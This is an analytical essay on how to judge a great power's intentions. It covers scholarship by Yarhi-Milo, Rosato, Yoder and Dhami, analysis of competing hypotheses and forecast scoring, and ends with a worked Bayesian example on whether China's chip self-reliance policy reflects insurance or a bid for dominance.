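Costly acts did not settle arguments about Soviet intentions, although in theory they should have. Carter's view of the Soviet Union changed drastically when it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed that Moscow was merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, likewise did not change his mind in response to Gorbachev's concessions. Both men defended their views long after leaving office, so they were probably not just speaking for their departments.

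Intelligence agencies inferred intentions largely from military strength, which they could track more precisely than anything else. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. An agency could make a similar mistake today by assuming that China won't risk a war over Taiwan until it can make its own chips.

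All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, so they don't show how Beijing judges Washington. Yarhi-Milo also left out public threats that carry audience costs, and did not try to establish whose judgements were correct.

People may weigh words and acts more sensibly when they see the two together. Powers and Strange (2025), in *Can rising powers reassure?*, described a hypothetical rising power to members of the American public and to staff at foreign policy think tanks and NGOs. They varied what the country said about foreign aid and investment and what it did. Behaviour that supported the existing international order generally made the country seem less threatening than supportive statements did. But when the behaviour was already reassuring, matching statements reduced the perceived threat substantially further.

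This suggests that words and policy are most persuasive together. Even together they may be unreliable, since a government with hostile plans could speak kindly and behave well until it was stronger.

### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which he means its plans to threaten or use force. He summarises the argument in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

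Only a handful of people know a state's strategic plans, and they can lie about them. Outsiders might try to infer the plans from the state's goals, but scholars with access to the archives still debate whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. Even knowing the goal might not reveal the plan, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying a rival.

A state's behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of its intentions. States can seldom tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and they rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful. An aggressive state has reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful one may try to look dangerous to deter attack. Even a correct judgement of a state's intentions can become out of date when leaders or circumstances change. Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and a fully risen China is virtually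 inevitable.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* The general case against such pessimism, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise it, is that a peaceful state should be able to find a cooperative act that requires a large enough sacrifice to be believed but not one too large to risk. Suppose a peaceful state would lose 10 by scrapping a missile force, while an aggressive state, which wanted to use the missiles, would lose 50. If each would gain 30 from being trusted, only the peaceful state will scrap them.

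Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), examines pairs of countries that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and argues that they remained mistrustful and struggled for advantage. Still, Britain and the United States did not go to war, so mistrust is compatible with quite different outcomes.

He argues persuasively against certainty about China's aims, but governments rarely need certainty to choose a policy. If firmness towards China is the better policy whenever the chance that it seeks dominance is above one in three, an official needs to know only whether the chance is that high.

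Rosato's most useful warning about self-reliance is that knowing a state's goal is not enough to know how it will pursue that goal. Even an analyst who was sure that China wanted self-reliance as insurance could not rule out that it would use force.

### Stating the question and the predictions

An analyst should start with hypotheses that can't both be true. China could want both security and leadership, so the analyst could ask which it would put first if the two conflicted. Judging Beijing's resolve requires a separate question, such as whether it would keep pursuing self-reliance if doing so slowed Chinese AI for several years.

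The next task is to write down what each hypothesis predicts, preferably before looking at the latest news. The insurance hypothesis predicts that a government will be content with several dependable suppliers, even if some are foreign, while the dominance hypothesis predicts that it will want other countries to have fewer alternatives.

Analysts can drop evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, though the same evidence may still help answer a different question. For example, state funding for chip plants does little to show whether Beijing wants insurance or dominance, but it is relevant to whether Beijing is serious about self-reliance.

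### Grading the evidence

The weight given to each remaining piece of evidence should depend on who was responsible for it, what they spent or gave up for it, how easily the government could reverse it, and whether the government meant outsiders to see it.

| Evidence | Who was responsible | Cost | Ease of reversal | Meant for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Xi's speeches on self-reliance** | The top leader | Almost none | Easy to reword | Yes, once published |
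| **State funding for chips** | The central government and state investors | High | Past spending is hard to recover; future spending can stop | Partly |
| **Limits on Nvidia chips** | Regulators, according to mostly unnamed sources | High, mainly for AI companies | Easy to loosen | Apparently not |
| **Continued purchases of foreign chips and tools** | Companies, with official permission or tolerance | Often cheaper than doing without | Easy to stop | No |

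These checks can conflict. Xi's speeches have the highest authority, but he gives up almost nothing by making them. The limits on Nvidia chips are easy to reverse, which makes them weaker evidence of commitment, but they slowed Chinese AI companies every month that Beijing kept them. The secrecy of the limits makes them less likely to be a performance for Washington, but it also means that outsiders may be wrong about what happened. An analyst should give a reported order less weight than a confirmed one, because news organisations could publish the same report even if no order existed.

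### Counting each decision once

Several policies can have one cause, just as ten newspapers have one source if they all carry the same Reuters story. If the Politburo decided at a single meeting to fund chip plants and restrict Nvidia, counting the two policies as independent signs of determination would exaggerate the evidence.

Circular reasoning can be hard to spot inside a large organisation. Yarhi-Milo found that American intelligence reports used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet capabilities, and then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst of China would make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing wants dominance, forecasting a huge increase in chip production on that basis, and then citing the forecast as proof of the aim.

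To avoid double counting, the analyst should ask how surprising the second item still is once the first is known. If the restrictions on Nvidia make the funding entirely predictable, whatever Beijing's level of resolve, the funding adds no further evidence of that resolve, so its likelihood ratio becomes 1.

### Recording predictions

After Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, people who had expected concessions to work and people who had expected them to fail could both explain the outcome in a way that fit their view. Writing predictions down in advance makes this harder.

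A useful prediction has a date, a probability and a clear way to check it. An analyst who thinks Beijing is determined to become self-reliant might predict, with 75 percent probability, that most of the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong in November 2026 will still be outside the mainland at the end of June 2027.

One common way to score such a forecast is to subtract the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't) from the probability and square the result, so lower scores are better. The analyst would score 0.06 if the chips stayed out and 0.56 if they didn't, while someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25 each time. One score is weak evidence, but an analyst who averages worse than 0.25 over 50 forecasts should stop trusting the method.

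### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a similar procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. They mark whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and remove items that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, check how far the conclusion depends on their assumptions, and list future events that would change their minds.

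ACH differs from Bayes' rule mainly in disregarding evidence in favour of a hypothesis when choosing the most likely one. This gives an advantage to vague hypotheses. The claim that China seeks dominance eventually, by whatever means, is hard to contradict because buying foreign chips can be read as catching up and refusing them as becoming independent. The insurance hypothesis makes more definite predictions, so an analyst using ACH may reject it over one inconsistent piece of evidence, even if it predicted everything else well. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was at the start.

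Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH and let the others work however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave the correct tribe a probability of 46 percent and the next most likely tribe 31 percent.

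| | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the correct tribe** | 36% | 33% |
| **Took account of the tribes' population shares** | 12% | 52% |
| **Considered how well each item distinguished the tribes** | 80% | 32% |
| **Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions** | 60% | 4% |

The analysts who used ACH were therefore about as accurate as the others, but less consistent. Only 64 percent reached a final conclusion that matched their own working, compared with all of the untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check.

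With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Most of the trained analysts departed from the method, and only five relied solely on contradictory evidence as ACH requires, so the result is better evidence about ACH as people use it than as Heuer designed it. Real intelligence problems are much messier than the one in the experiment, but Dhami and colleagues saw no reason to expect ACH to do better with poor information than with good.

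ACH encouraged analysts to check what distinguishes the hypotheses and what would change the conclusion. Both habits are worth keeping and are part of a good Bayesian analysis.

Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative, though they warn that analysts may need help with the calculations. They also recommend "consider the opposite", in which people imagine how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. Suppose Beijing had let in every H200 it could get. An analyst who would have seen that as a rush for AI supremacy should hesitate before treating Beijing's refusal of the chips as a plan for AI supremacy too.

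### A worked example

An analyst can use the four kinds of evidence about China's chip policy to answer both questions. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. To judge resolve, the analyst compares a government determined to pursue self-reliance despite serious costs with one that isn't. To judge purpose, the analyst compares dominance with insurance and leaves the other four purposes aside.

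| Evidence | Probability if determined | Probability if not | Ratio | Probability if seeking dominance | Probability if seeking insurance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speeches** | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| **Funding** | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| **Limits on Nvidia chips** | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| **Continued foreign purchases** | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

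If the analyst starts with an even chance that Beijing is determined, the odds are 1. Multiplying by 1.1, 2, 4 and 0.6 gives odds of 5.28, or a probability of 84 percent. The continued purchases lower the estimate because a determined government would be less likely to allow them, but they don't outweigh the other evidence.

If the funding and the limits on Nvidia chips came from one decision, the analyst should count only the stronger item. The odds are then 1.1 × 4 × 0.6, or 2.64, and the probability is 73 percent. If the two were only partly connected, the analyst might still give the funding a ratio of 1.4, which would raise the probability to 79 percent.

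To estimate purpose, suppose the analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that Beijing seeks dominance, or odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 1.03, 1, 1.1 and 1 gives odds of 0.49, or about 33 percent. A starting estimate of 10 percent would rise to 11, and one of 50 percent would rise to 53. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the analyst's starting estimate.

The ratio most open to dispute is the 1.1 for the limits on Nvidia chips. A government that feared a cut-off might be expected to stockpile as many H200s as possible, so someone could argue that refusing them was twice as likely under dominance, which would raise the final estimate to 47 percent. But a government seeking dominance would also badly want the computing power. If the refusal was slightly less likely under dominance, with a ratio of 0.8, the estimate would fall to 26 percent.

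If firmness is the better policy whenever the chance of dominance is above one in three, reasonable analysts at different points in this range could use the same evidence to recommend opposite policies. They should argue about their starting estimates and how to interpret the chip limits, rather than about how forceful Xi sounds.

### Why resolve is easier to judge than purpose

The evidence in the example is much better for telling a determined government from a half-hearted one than for telling two determined governments apart, because both determined governments would pay for chip plants and turn down foreign chips.

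Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why states can more easily show that they are willing to fight for something than that their goals are compatible with a rival's.

A state often benefits from showing determination. A country that arms itself is better prepared if war comes, and one that builds chip plants gains its own supply of chips. Showing harmless intentions, however, usually means giving something up. China could make itself less threatening by continuing to depend on foreign chipmaking machines, but this would be dangerous even if it wanted only security.

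Changes in power also make peaceful behaviour harder to interpret, because a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while others could still stop it. Its threats are easier to interpret, since a state that is willing to fight while it is weak will probably be more willing when it is strong. Similarly, if China turns down foreign chips while its own are inferior, it is unlikely to become less committed to self-reliance as they improve. But if it shares technology while it needs customers, it might stop once it no longer needs them.

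Finally, a single act can serve several goals. Yoder notes that China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. Washington cares much more about some of these than others, and a government with threatening aims would pretend to have the harmless ones. China's limits on Nvidia chips are ambiguous in the same way.

A state bargaining over several issues has more reason to be honest about its priorities. According to Yoder, the United States acknowledged in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

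Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. He suggests, for instance, that a declining power could withdraw from a region and see what the rising power does with its new freedom. Washington could try something similar by relaxing one chip control and leaving it relaxed for several years. This would be a better test than the H20 decision, but a damaging one if China did seek dominance.

### Observations that would separate the purposes

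The table gives one observation that would favour each of the six readings.

| Purpose | Observation that would favour it | Why it would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurance** | Beijing cuts subsidies once China has several dependable suppliers, including foreign ones | A government seeking dominance would keep going |
| **Preparation for conflict** | The armed forces and strategic stockpiles get scarce chips before profitable companies do, by a fixed date | A government focused on industry would put productive companies first |
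| **Industrial development** | Beijing closes a secure but unprofitable chip plant and lets its customers import | A government worried about a cut-off would keep the plant open |
| **Dominance** | With its own supply secure, China stops other countries from buying the tools to make chips themselves | A government seeking insurance would gain little from their dependence |
| **Bargaining** | China scales back its chip programme soon after Washington loosens its controls | Most of the other purposes would require the programme to continue |
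| **Domestic politics** | The slogans continue while budgets and purchasing rules lapse, with no foreign concession to explain it | The other purposes require results as well as loyalty |

Some of these observations may be years away. China doesn't yet have a secure supply of advanced chips, so nobody can see whether it would stop once it had one. Observers can more easily see who gets scarce chips now, although military purchases are often secret.

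Suppose China offered to license its chipmaking tools to countries that wanted their own industries. If the probability of such an offer is 0.30 for a government seeking insurance and 0.05 for one seeking dominance, the offer would lower the estimate of dominance in the worked example from 33 percent to about 8 percent. Without an offer, the estimate would rise only to 40 percent, because most governments seeking insurance wouldn't make one either.

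If China offered a licence it could cancel at any time, buyers would be as dependent on it as if it had sold them the chips. If they received the designs, the training and the right to make their own spare parts, China would have given up much of its power to cut them off later.
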